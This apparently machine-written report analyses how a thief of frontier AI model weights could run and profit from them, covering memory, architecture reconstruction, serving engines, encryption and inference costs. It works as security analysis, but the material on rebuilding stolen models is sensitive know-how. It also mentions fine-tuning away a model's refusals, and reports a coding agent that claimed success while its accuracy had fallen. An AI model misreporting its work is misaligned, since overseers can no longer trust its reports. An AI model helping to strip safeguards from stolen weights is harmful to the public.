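# Practical obstacles to profiting from stolen AI model weights

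## What a thief of model weights has, and what is still missing

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns in training. They are stored in files that can be copied. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mostly keep these files secret and sell only access to the running model. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to develop it. But the thief earns nothing from it until somebody runs it, which takes chips, software, money and users.

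Developers take the threat seriously enough to delay training because of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed this delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the delay at six weeks or more and said that no particular incident had prompted it.

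### What is in the file

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, processes text in pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of a word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by one table of weights after another, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. Engineers call this use of a trained model inference. Developers count and price both input and output text in tokens.

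Training comes before inference and is the process of finding the weights, which start as random numbers. A computer repeatedly has the model predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse some requests. Both training and inference run on chips, meaning processors built for AI work, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells. Each chip has its own fast memory.

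The weights are useless without the architecture, which is the plan developers choose before training begins. It sets how many layers of calculation a model has, how large each table of weights is, and in what order the software applies them. The architecture takes up far less space than the weights, which run to terabytes for a leading model, and an engineer can remember its main points.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download and run, as Meta has done with several of its Llama models. Because these models are free, a stolen model is valuable only to the extent that it can do what they cannot.

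A competitor can also imitate a model without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The competitor sends a very large number of questions to a rival's model through its API (the online interface through which developers sell access) and uses the answers as training data. TDWI (2026), an education body for data professionals, describes the result as a model that approximates the original on the kinds of task the competitor asked about. A thief of the weights has the original model itself. TDWI puts the cost of the queries at perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars and notes that they leave traces in the developer's logs.

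### What the file cost to make

In May 2024 the US research organisation RAND (2024) published a study of how to protect model weights from theft. It focused on weights because they bring together everything expensive that goes into an advanced model: computation, training data and improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A single GPU would have needed thousands of years to do the computation for GPT-4.

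Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the record cost of a training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars, though these estimates have wide margins of error. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, found that 47–67% of the cost of developing such models goes to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and only 2–6% to energy. It expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs kept rising at the same rate.

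Even these figures leave out most of what a developer spends, because the final training run comes only after much research and experimentation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less in total, but their final runs also took a minority of the money, about 23% and 12% respectively. Three companies is a small sample, though they differ a lot in size and business model.

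A stolen file saves a thief whatever the thief would otherwise have spent to get an equally good model. This can be much less than the developer spent, so the file isn't necessarily worth ten times the cost of the run that produced it. If most of the developer's money went on finding out what works, a rival who learns this from publications, rumours or the model's own behaviour can skip much of the search. Denain and Wu make this point about competitors in general. They mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, but say that their spending figures neither confirm nor refute the idea that followers catch up cheaply. A criminal group could not afford to train a leading model at all, and its realistic alternative is to download an open-weight model for free. The developer's training bill is therefore a poor guide to what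 the weights are worth to either kind of thief.

The thief also lacks the training data, the records of failed experiments and the staff who learned from them. Without these, the thief has no means of making a successor to the stolen model.

### RAND's two prerequisites

According to RAND's study, once an attacker has the weights, abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is "eminently feasible" and has only two prerequisites.

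A thief still needs computing power for inference. RAND put the cost at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. (It also gives the figure as $0.0065 per word, but this is a slip, since by its own ratio of four tokens to three words, that is roughly the price of a thousand words.) At half a cent per thousand tokens, a million words of answers would cost less than $7, and the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

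The other is the architecture. RAND considers it harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is so small and so many employees need to know it, and adds that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights anyway. *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, an online forum discussion, describes what this would involve. A weights file contains at least a list of the tables and their sizes, often with a descriptive name for each, and an engineer can guess a lot about the layers and their order from these. Some details are missing, such as the activation function, a simple formula that the model applies to the numbers between one table and the next. If the developer used a standard one throughout, the thief could try the known candidates in turn and see which gives the best answers.

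If the model has an unusual design, the missing parts are harder to rebuild. One contributor guessed that the work could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the developer had added. The contributor noted that getting Google's Gemma models to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a published description and a (faulty) implementation to start from. But the same contributor thought it unrealistic that a thief would have only the weights, since someone able to steal them could very likely steal important parts of the code too. That seems right for most thefts one can imagine, so an unusual design would more likely slow a thief down than stop them.

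In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, says that stealing the weights bypasses at least hundreds of millions of dollars of cost, while the cost of running them is "negligible". Knowing the architecture and having the skill to set the model up are "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. The thief also escapes the developer's controls. The developer can monitor what customers do through its API but not what happens to a copy on someone else's machines, and if it has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the thief can remove the refusals with a little further training (fine-tuning). Some users would value a copy without monitoring or refusals more than the original.

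Rodriguez asked Nevo whether newer models would soon make a stolen one worthless, and Nevo said that depends on the thief's purpose. In a race between countries for the most capable models, a stolen model's age matters, though the theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. For someone who wants to do a particular terrible thing and has a model that can help, a better model appearing a few months later makes no difference.

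RAND and Nevo are mainly concerned with abuse, which may need very few tokens. Someone who wants help with one attack can run the model at a loss for a week and count it a success. A business has to serve its customers every day and take in more than it pays out, so a cost that is negligible next to the training bill can still be large next to the income. Even when each token is cheap, the total can be large. Anthropic was on course to spend about $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on computation for inference, according to an Epoch AI breakdown based on the company's "optimistic" projections, which the news outlet The Information reported that December. Anthropic's total spending on computation and infrastructure has since reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

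RAND's half a cent is also a 2024 average. It reflects the cost of tokens for someone who already had suitable machines and kept them busy. Whether a thief could match it depends on memory and serving software, covered in the next section, and on today's cost per token, calculated in the section after that.

### Who the thieves are and how they could gain

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources. In the interview, Nevo gave each class a rough budget for a single operation: up to $1,000 for an amateur, $10,000 for a professional looking for easy targets, $1 million for a crime syndicate, $10 million for a routine operation by a capable state, and $1 billion for a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates because they start with access that others have to break in to get. A competing company has no class of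 its own, but it might bribe an insider or buy the file from whoever took it.

These budgets cover only the theft, so they are little guide to who could run the model afterwards. Attackers may well rank differently on that ability. A competitor with data centres and paying customers is better placed to use a stolen model than a group of excellent hackers with neither.

There are four ways to gain from stolen weights, and they cover most of the human motives listed in Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*. The thief can run the model and sell access to it, as the developer does, which requires chips, software and repeat customers. The thief can instead sell the weights themselves. This leaves the buyer to supply the chips, but the thief must find a buyer who trusts that the weights are genuine and will keep quiet about them. A company or a state can use the model in-house for its own research,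 programming or intelligence work, which requires chips but no customers. Lastly, someone can publish the weights out of conviction, spite or a wish to show off. This requires hardly anything and brings in no money, so the obstacles to profit don't prevent it.

### When a theft pays

Whether any of this is worth doing comes down to a sum:

**profit = income or value of use − cost of theft − cost of set-up − cost of running − expected loss from discovery**

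The first term is what customers pay if the operator sells access, or, if the operator uses the model in-house, how much more the model's work is worth than that of the best lawfully available model. The expected loss from discovery is the chance that someone identifies the stolen copy, multiplied by the harm to the operator from lost business, seized equipment, prosecution or sanctions.

Stealing model weights is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training. But the thief profits only if customers pay well above the cost of running the model.

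As a hypothetical example, suppose that theft and set-up together cost $1 million, that customers pay $6 per million tokens, and that running the model costs $5 per million, which is RAND's figure of half a cent per thousand. The thief earns $1 on every million tokens and must sell a trillion tokens to recover the initial $1 million. Generating those tokens costs $5 million, five times as much as the theft and set-up. If the thief runs the model less efficiently than RAND's figure assumes, and spends $6 or more per million tokens, no volume of sales will recover the money. This calculation leaves out the risk of discovery, which presumably rises with every customer.

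The following sections take the cost of theft as given, with RAND's budgets as a rough guide, and examine the other terms. "The hardware and software needed to run a stolen model" covers the cost of set-up, and "What it costs to run the copy at scale" covers the cost of running. "Getting enough chips, and what suppliers can see" covers two terms, because a shortage of chips limits an operator's sales and a supplier who notices something odd makes discovery more likely. "Recognising a stolen model from its answers" covers the other main route to discovery, and "Finding buyers before the model loses its value" covers income. "What thieves have done in practice" compares the sum with the record of actual thefts, and "Who can profit in spite of the running costs" applies it to criminal groups, competitors and states.

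## The hardware and software needed to run a stolen model

The operator of a stolen model (whoever runs the copy, whether or not they stole it) must fit the weights into the chips' fast memory before the model can produce any tokens. A leading model is far too large for any one chip, so its memory needs determine the smallest machine that can run it. The operator also needs software that performs the model's calculations correctly on that machine and fast enough to be useful.

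### How much memory a model takes

The memory needed is a simple sum:

**memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache per conversation × active conversations**

A parameter is a single weight, which takes two bytes at 16-bit precision and half a byte at 4-bit precision. The KV cache is a record of the conversation so far, which the model reads each time it produces a token.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, has about a trillion parameters, so its weights take about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses K2.6 to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce, but warns that outsiders know little about how closed models differ from it.

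AI chips usually come in servers of eight. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips have 1,536 GB of memory and eight of the newer B300s have 2,304 GB, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a blog post by Umans, a small company that sells access to open-weight models. At 4 bits, K2.6 takes up about a third of the B200 server's memory. At 16 bits, it is too large for the B200 server and fills 87% of the B300 server. Half a server can be enough, since the instructions in vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* list four B300s as a tested set-up. Nvidia's much larger GB200 rack connects 72 chips fast enough for them to work as one machine. Epoch AI puts its memory at 13.4 TB, enough for six copies of K2.6 at 16 bits.

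The server needs memory for the KV cache as well as the weights. A model refers back to the whole conversation each time it produces a token. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text every time, the software stores a set of numbers (the "keys" and "values" that give the cache its name) for every token so far. For K2.6, Epoch AI calculates that a request with 8,000 tokens of input needs about 280 megabytes, or 35 kilobytes per token. An eight-B200 server has 1,036 GB left after loading the 4-bit weights, enough for about 3,700 such conversations. AI agents that write software often work with much longer texts. At 128,000 tokens, each conversation needs about 4.5 GB, and the same server has room for only about 230. Both counts are upper limits, because the software also needs some working memory and the chips may be too slow to handle that many conversations at once.

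Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, is several times larger. It came out in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, and its file takes up 1.56 TB. (At exactly half a byte each, the parameters would take 1.4 TB, but the 4-bit format also stores scale factors, and some of the tables are at 16 bits.) The file is about 25 GB too large for the memory of eight B200s, so an operator with one such server needs either a second server or newer chips. The chip maker AMD (2026) calculated that on eight of its MI355X chips, K3's weights take 191 of the 288 GB on each chip, and a single conversation of a million tokens takes another 14 GB.

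At 35 kilobytes per token, K2.6 would need about 35 GB of memory for a conversation of a million tokens. K3 needs less than half of this because most of its layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a record of every token. A larger model needs more memory for its weights, but it can need less for each conversation.

The table below compares the weights alone with the memory of three machines. The model with 10 trillion parameters is hypothetical.

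| Model | Bits per weight | Weights | Eight B200s (1.5 TB) | Eight B300s (2.3 TB) | GB200 rack (13.4 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | 4 | 0.5 TB | fits | fits | fits |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | 16 | 2 TB | too large | fits | fits |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | mostly 4 | 1.56 TB | too large | fits | fits |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 16 | 5.6 TB | too large | too large | fits |
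| Hypothetical, 10 trillion | 4 | 5 TB | too large | too large | fits |
| Hypothetical, 10 trillion | 16 | 20 TB | too large | too large | too large |

It's hard to say which row applies to the models most worth stealing, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly don't publish the sizes of their leading models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates sizes by testing how many obscure facts a model gets right. Its estimates for four of Moonshot's trillion-parameter models range from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion, and it has no true sizes to check its estimates for Anthropic's Claude models against. An error of 30 or 40% wouldn't matter much for a model the size of K2.6, but for one the size of K3 it could change whether a single server appears to be enough. A thief wouldn't have to rely on estimates, because they could see the size of the file when copying it.

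### Mixture of experts and quantisation

K2.6 and K3 are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many smaller blocks of weights, called experts, instead of one very large block. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, and the software runs only those with the highest scores. K3 has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 of them for each token, plus two that it always uses. About 104 billion of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are active for any one token, compared with 32 billion of K2.6's one trillion.

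Mixture of experts reduces calculation but not memory. K2.6 does only about a thirtieth of the arithmetic it would do if it used every weight. But the next token, or another user's, may need different experts, so as AMD points out, all the experts have to stay loaded across the chips. An operator with one customer therefore needs as much memory for the weights as an operator with a thousand, which makes the design better suited to large companies with many users than to a small group with stolen weights.

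A model can run on a machine with too little memory to hold it, but much more slowly. The programmer Simon Willison has written about Dan Woods's experiments in "streaming experts", which means leaving most of the model on a disk and loading the experts as each token needs them. For K2.6 at 4 bits, each token uses 16 GB of active weights. If a drive reads 10 GB per second and none of the experts are already in memory, each token takes 1.6 seconds, and a 750-word answer takes almost half an hour. Reusing experts from one token to the next would shorten this. Someone with a few very valuable questions might accept the delay, but paying customers wouldn't.

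Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so going from 16 bits to 4 involves a lot of rounding. Engineers reduce the rounding error by giving each small group of weights its own scale factor. The resulting file is a quarter of the size, and the chips can read it about four times as fast.

How much accuracy a model loses when its weights are rounded to 4 bits depends largely on who does the rounding and when. Moonshot AI trained K3 with 4-bit weights from the first stage after its basic training, so that training could compensate for the rounding. A thief who copies a 16-bit file has to round the weights after training is finished. This takes very little computation compared with training, and companies do it routinely (the vLLM instructions for B300 chips use a version of K2.6 in Nvidia's own 4-bit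 format), but the result may be slightly worse than the original. If the stolen model is only a little better than the free ones, even a small loss of accuracy could remove much of its advantage. A thief may also find that the developer has already prepared a 4-bit version for its own customers.

### Working out the architecture

An operator with enough memory can load the tables of weights, but the software also needs the architecture to apply them correctly. A contributor to *How useful could stolen AI model weights be* pointed out that some file formats include architectural details as well as the names and sizes of the tables. But the same contributor thought that a leading model has too many tables for anyone to find the right arrangement by brute force alone.

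Judging by K3, the number of tables probably isn't the main difficulty. AMD worked out how much of the model each chip would hold by reading the headers for 497,220 tables in the file, nearly all of which are repeats. K3 has 92 layers with 896 experts each. Every expert has three tables, and each of those is stored in two parts, the 4-bit values and their scale factors. These parts account for 494,592 of the total, so someone who understands one expert in one layer understands more than 99% of the list.

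Details that aren't stored as tables are harder to work out. For example, a thief can see from the file that K3 has 896 experts, but the number the software should use for each token is a setting, which developers normally keep in a separate small file. K3 also uses a new activation function, SiTU, where its predecessor K2.5 used a common one, SwiGLU. A thief who tried the known functions one by one would never find one that the developer had just invented.

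The forum contributors were unsure what would happen if the thief guessed wrong. One asked the AI model Claude and got a confident answer that a wrong activation function would produce obvious nonsense, but the contributor thought language models were resilient enough that it "might just work". The person who started the discussion worried that the thief could end up with a working but inferior version of the model.

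LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a subtle error that engineers made while adapting SGLang, a free program for running models, to K3's new design. An early version recalculated one quantity with a slightly different formula from the one used elsewhere in the program. Every output looked correct, but the model's internal record of the conversation gradually drifted from the true values. The engineers fixed the problem because they had a correct version to compare with. A thief with only the weights might never find such an error, and would have a model that seems fine in short tests but gets worse over long tasks. The thief could compare answers with the developer's version if the developer already sells access to the model, but not if the model is unreleased.

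In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo conceded that one can't always fully infer the architecture from the weights. Filling the gaps takes much less work than training a model, but it could still be a lot for a criminal group with a few programmers. A thief who had also taken some of the developer's code would avoid most of this work. The thief could read the activation function, the settings and the order of the layers from the code, even if it depended too heavily on the developer's own systems to run elsewhere.

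The thief also needs the tokeniser, which translates text into numbered tokens and back. K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. Its weights contain a row of numbers for each token but don't show which piece of text the token stands for, so without the tokeniser the thief couldn't convert prompts into input or read the model's output. Developers usually keep this small file next to the weights, so a thief is unlikely to miss it.

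### Free engines, and what they don't cover

Software that runs a model correctly can still be extremely slow. In one experiment, Kamahori, Li and colleagues started with a simple implementation of a 397-billion-parameter model on four AMD chips, which produced 12.8 tokens per second. After they optimised the software, the same chips produced 2,242 tokens per second, about 175 times as many.

Programs called serving engines provide most of this speed. They group requests from many users, manage the KV caches, reuse work when two requests begin with the same text, and divide the model among the chips. The two best-known engines, vLLM and SGLang, are free and open source, so an operator doesn't have to steal or write one. A model of a familiar design needs very little further work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* says that the model has the same architecture as K2.5 and that users can reuse their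 existing set-up. The vLLM instructions for K2.6 are a few lines of commands.

K3 took much more work. LMSYS says that most of SGLang's existing software already applied to K2.5, whereas K3 broke assumptions nearly everywhere. For example, engines rely on a cache entry never changing once written, which makes it safe for two users to share one. But in 69 of K3's 93 layers, the model overwrites its record of the conversation with every token, so the engineers had to rebuild cache sharing, request scheduling and other parts of the engine. The existing code for running experts on the chips didn't work with K3 without changes either.

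The engines supported K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, but vLLM (2026) explains that this kind of support rarely comes from a single piece of work after a release. Moonshot shared details of the architecture in advance and contributed the first version of the code. Engineers from Nvidia, AMD and Inferact (a company closely involved with vLLM) also worked on it. vLLM had also proposed that Moonshot announce the model before publishing the weights, to give the engineers a stable period for testing. The public part of that period, from the announcement in mid-July to the release on 27 July, lasted less than two weeks.

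The operator of a stolen model with an equally unusual design would get none of this help. The developer wouldn't supply the code, and the operator could hardly ask the open-source community for advice without revealing what they had. But each new design that an open-weight developer publishes extends what the engines can run. vLLM has since supported a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from its first day too. If a closed model uses the same ideas as the published ones, most of the work is already done. Only their developers know whether the leading closed models do.

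### Moving to other chips and dividing up the model

The weights are only numbers and will work on any chip with enough memory, but the code that runs them fast is less portable. Its innermost routines, called kernels, tell a chip how to move data and multiply tables of numbers, and engineers write them for one type of chip. vLLM has separate Nvidia and AMD versions of K3 where the hardware differs. At the time of its preview in July 2026, the team was making final adjustments to the Nvidia kernels, while the AMD version was at an initial stage. A thief could even steal working code that the operator can't use because the developer runs its model on different chips. Google, for example, runs its models on its own chips, called TPUs.

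The operator must also decide how to divide the model among the chips. One method, tensor parallelism, gives each chip a slice of every table. The chips work on every token together and must combine their results in every layer, so they need very fast connections. Another method, pipeline parallelism, gives each chip several complete, consecutive layers, and each chip passes its results to the next. This needs less communication, but chips sit idle unless there are enough requests to keep every stage busy.

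These choices affect how much memory is needed. K2.6 and K3 store their caches in a compressed form that tensor parallelism can't divide, so every chip holds a complete copy, according to LMSYS. With these copies, the eight-B200 server that seemed to have room for 3,700 short conversations with K2.6 has room for only about 460. A newer method stores a different part of every conversation on each chip. LMSYS found that this let eight chips cache about 7.9 times as much text for K3. An operator who doesn't know about such methods, or whose engine doesn't support them for the stolen model, may need several times as much hardware as the developer to serve the same number of people.

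Speed also depends on tuning. When SGLang first ran K3 for a single user, it produced 44 tokens per second. LMSYS lists 15 rounds of improvements that raised this to about 113. Several of these rounds used kernels that Nvidia supplied or helped write.

### The software around the model

The weights are only part of the product that customers use. The operator also needs software that puts each conversation into the exact format the model learned in training, detects when the model requests a tool (such as a web search or a program that runs code), carries out the request and returns the result. Customers judge the model by the whole product, so mistakes in this software can make a very good model look mediocre.

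Moonshot AI found that companies running identical copies of its open-weight models got inconsistent results. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says the company "learned the hard way" that besides publishing a model, it also had to make sure the model ran correctly elsewhere. Moonshot released a set of tests for this purpose. When the cloud company DigitalOcean first tried them on its own version of K3, it got 30 failures. Of these, 26 occurred because DigitalOcean hadn't built the K3 feature that lets users add new tools in the middle of a conversation. Its system gave no error message, but the added tools never worked. Willison also considers tool use especially fragile, because models learn very specific conventions for it and small deviations are hard to diagnose.

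K3's output quality also depends on how the surrounding software handles its reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and it was trained with the reasoning from earlier turns still in the conversation. If the software leaves that reasoning out, quality may become "highly unstable", according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026).

The evidence suggests that, at least for programming, a stolen model would not be much worse without the developer's own products, provided that the replacement software is compatible. According to Moonshot's model card, K3 scored 67.5 on a programming test called DeepSWE with Moonshot's own agent software and 67.3 with a simple public alternative. On another test, which Moonshot wrote itself, K3 scored 73.7 with Anthropic's software and 72.9 with Moonshot's. Good agent software is easy to get, but a thief may fail to follow the small conventions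 that connect it to the model, having no documentation for them and no official tests to run.

### How far coding agents lower the barrier

Until recently, an operator who needed a new inference engine, or a version of one for different chips, had to find specialists. In 2026, several groups tested whether AI coding agents could do this work.

In *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li et al., 2026), teams of AI agents wrote complete serving engines, starting from an empty folder. One agent planned the work, another wrote the code, a third checked that the answers were still correct, and a fourth measured the speed. For a small model with 8 billion parameters, the agents' engine matched vLLM's performance after 25 hours. A 397-billion-parameter model on AMD chips was a harder test because the standard version of SGLang didn't run it on those chips. The agents' engine achieved 2.3 times the performance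 of a version of SGLang that the researchers had got working and tuned. After agents spent 105 hours optimising each engine, the new one still achieved 1.37 times SGLang's performance.

For a thief, the most important detail is that the agents started with more than the weights. They also had a correct (if slow) reference implementation of the model and a program that checked new versions against it. Someone with only the weights file has neither. The agents also used a library of notes on how existing engines work. Without it, the engine for the small model reached only about 1,100 tokens per second, compared with roughly 10,000 for the full system. The experiments therefore show that agents are very good at speeding up a working model, particularly if the techniques are already public, but they provide little evidence about whether agents could work out an undocumented design. Each experiment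 also used a single server, so none tested dividing a model among several.

Moving code between chips has become cheap but not reliable. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) asked Claude Code to move ten research projects from Nvidia chips to Google's TPUs. Eight succeeded, with $2 to $23 of AI use per project and an average of 2.4 human interventions. Of the 70 attempts to run the code, 53 failed, almost half of them without an error message. In one case the agent reported success although the model's accuracy had fallen from 86.5% to 84.9%, which the researchers noticed because they had results from the original chips. These projects trained small models. Serving a model with a trillion parameters is a different and larger job, so the prices show only that the agents' labour is cheap.

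Results are weaker for chips that few people have written code for. Chun (2026) notes in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* that the accuracy of leading models collapses on such chips. Chun's system avoided this by having agents study the documentation and measure the chip's behaviour before writing anything. In 12 days, it made three kernels for a 12-billion-parameter model run 9.3 times as fast as the manufacturer's own versions on a chip from FuriosaAI. *KForge* (2026) uses agents similarly on an Intel graphics chip for which nobody had published well-tuned kernels, and *EngineAgent* (2026) does so for phones, where it was faster and cheaper than general coding agents. An operator who can't get Nvidia chips therefore has more options than before, though a complete engine for a much larger model would take far more work than these three kernels.

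The stolen model may be the best programmer available to the thief. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. A thief who gets a leading model to run correctly but slowly could use it in the same way, so the main difficulty is getting the first working copy. The forum guess that a very unusual design could take up to millions of person-years assumed that people would have to reinvent the algorithms. That guess now looks too high, but none of these experiments provides a better estimate.

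### Encrypted weights

Everything so far assumes that the thief can read the file. Nevo mentioned encryption among the further defences a thief may have to overcome. Encryption scrambles a file using a secret number called a key, and without the key the file looks like random data. The thief can't study the table names or sizes or run any part of the model, and learns only roughly how big the file is.

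Guessing the encryption key is infeasible. Keys are commonly 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A machine that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would need more than five million years, on average, to find the right one. Buying more chips or better software makes no practical difference, whereas money and skill can reduce all the other obstacles in this section.

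Ordinary servers decrypt the weights before they run a model, because chips can't compute with encrypted numbers at a useful speed. A thief who copies the weights from a running server's memory therefore gets them unencrypted, whereas a copy taken from a backup or intercepted on a network may be useless without the key. Developers can reduce this risk with confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip and releases the key only to approved software. The thief then also has to steal the key or defeat the chip's protections. Insiders whose jobs give them access to the decrypted weights don't have to do either.

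### From one copy to a service

Umans's experience with K3 shows how different running a model is from running a business on it. Umans had no agreement with Moonshot and no advance information, so it relied on the public download, the free engines that had newly added support for K3, and staff who already ran other large models. A competent operator with a stolen model of a well-documented design would be in roughly the same position.

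Within a day, Umans had K3 working on two servers with eight B200s each. It could use tools and understand images, and it eventually handled a prompt of more than a million tokens. But Umans called the set-up "a lab result, not a product". It could safely hold only two agent sessions at a time. With four or eight, the memory for KV caches almost filled up and the sessions stopped making progress.

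Umans then spent several days comparing other arrangements. A single server with eight B300s handled 16 new requests at once at an acceptable speed. A pair of B300 servers, one processing the prompts and the other generating the answers, handled 64, and Umans sold this version to its customers. It recommends four such servers, or 32 chips, as the basic unit for a real service, and more than one unit if the service has to keep running when something breaks. vLLM's *Kimi K3* gives eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips as the minimum and advises several servers for real traffic, while Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more.

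A company or state that wants a K3-sized model for a few of its own researchers can manage with eight suitable chips and a small team. An operator who wants to sell access needs at least four to eight times as many chips, and people to keep them running. An operator who stopped at the first version that works would have to recover the cost of sixteen chips from two customers at a time.

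## What it costs to run the copy at scale

An operator pays for chips by the hour but charges users by the token. The chips cost the same whether they serve one user or several hundred, so the cost per token depends mainly on how many people use the model at once.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two stages, called prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt and fill the KV cache. Because they process the prompt's tokens in parallel, they can load a table of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so they spend most of the time on arithmetic.

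During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips reload the weights from memory for every token. The arithmetic is quick by comparison, so the chips spend most of this stage waiting for data.

Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once. After a chip loads a table of weights, it can apply the table to a hundred users' tokens almost as quickly as to one. The number of requests a server processes at the same time is called the batch size. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) explains that all the requests in a batch share one reading of the weights, so doubling the batch size halves the cost per token as long as memory is the bottleneck.

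Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates where the saving stops. In the simplest case, a single chip runs a model that uses all its weights for every token, and the prompts are short. The time to read the weights is the same for any batch size, while the time for arithmetic grows with each request. The best batch size is the one at which the two times are equal:

**best batch size = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)**

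To generate a token for each request in a batch, the chip reads each weight once and uses it in one multiplication and one addition per request. Reading time and arithmetic time both grow in proportion to the model's size, so the best batch size doesn't depend on it. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about a million billion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.3 terabytes per second, so its best batch size is about 300 requests. Smaller batches leave the operator paying for idle arithmetic units, while larger ones make users wait longer without making tokens cheaper.

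Batching helps less with long conversations. The server reads the weights once for the whole batch, but it has to read each user's KV cache separately, and that cache grows with the conversation.

### A full rack in theory

In May 2026, Epoch AI worked through a realistic case in which Kimi K2.6 runs on a GB200 rack with 72 chips, and each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. These lengths are slightly above the average on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

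The rack's memory can deliver 576 TB per second. K2.6's weights take up 500 GB at 4 bits, so reading them once takes 0.868 milliseconds. The rack reads them once for each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 0.868 seconds. Reading one user's KV cache 1,000 times adds about half a millisecond. For a batch of B users, reading from memory therefore takes 0.868 + 0.0005 × B seconds.

The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per user for the prompt and 0.5 for the answer, or 0.0015 × B seconds for the batch. (Epoch AI gives 0.3 milliseconds for the answer at one point but uses 0.5 in its final formula. The lower figure would raise the rack's maximum output by about 15%.)

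The rack can do both kinds of work at once. While it waits for weights to write some users' answers, it does the arithmetic for other users' prompts. A batch therefore takes as long as the slower of the two. Up to about 869 users, that is the reading from memory:

**output tokens per second = 1,000 × B ÷ (0.868 + 0.0005 × B)**

With more than 869 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and output stays at about 667,000 tokens per second however many people join.

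| Users at the same time (B) | Seconds per batch | Output tokens per second | Share of maximum output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1,150 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 11,500 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 109,000 | 16% |
| 869 | 1.30 | 667,000 | 100% |

The rack takes only 6% longer to serve 100 users than to serve one. Even with 100 users waiting for answers at once, it produces less than a fifth of its maximum output.

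### How real machines differ

Actual racks are slower. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 runs of K2.5, which has the same architecture, from a public collection of speed tests. The calculation matched the runs best when it assumed that chips achieve 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised memory speed, and that every step has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. These corrections lower the rack's maximum to about 400,000 output tokens per second. This figure is still an extrapolation, because the largest test run used much less than a full rack.

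At very small batch sizes, the table is wrong in both directions. One error makes these batches look too slow. The table assumes that the rack reads all of K2.6's weights for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model with few users needs only some of its experts. By Erdil's formula, if each token uses a fraction f of the experts and the router picks evenly among them, a batch of b requests needs on average a share of 1 − (1 − f)^b. For Kimi K3, where f is 16/896, one user needs less than 2% of the experts, ten users need about 16%, and 100 users need more than 80%.

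The fixed delay has the opposite effect. If each step takes at least 5 milliseconds and produces one token, a lone user can get at most 200 tokens per second, rather than the 1,150 in the table, however little data the rack has to read.

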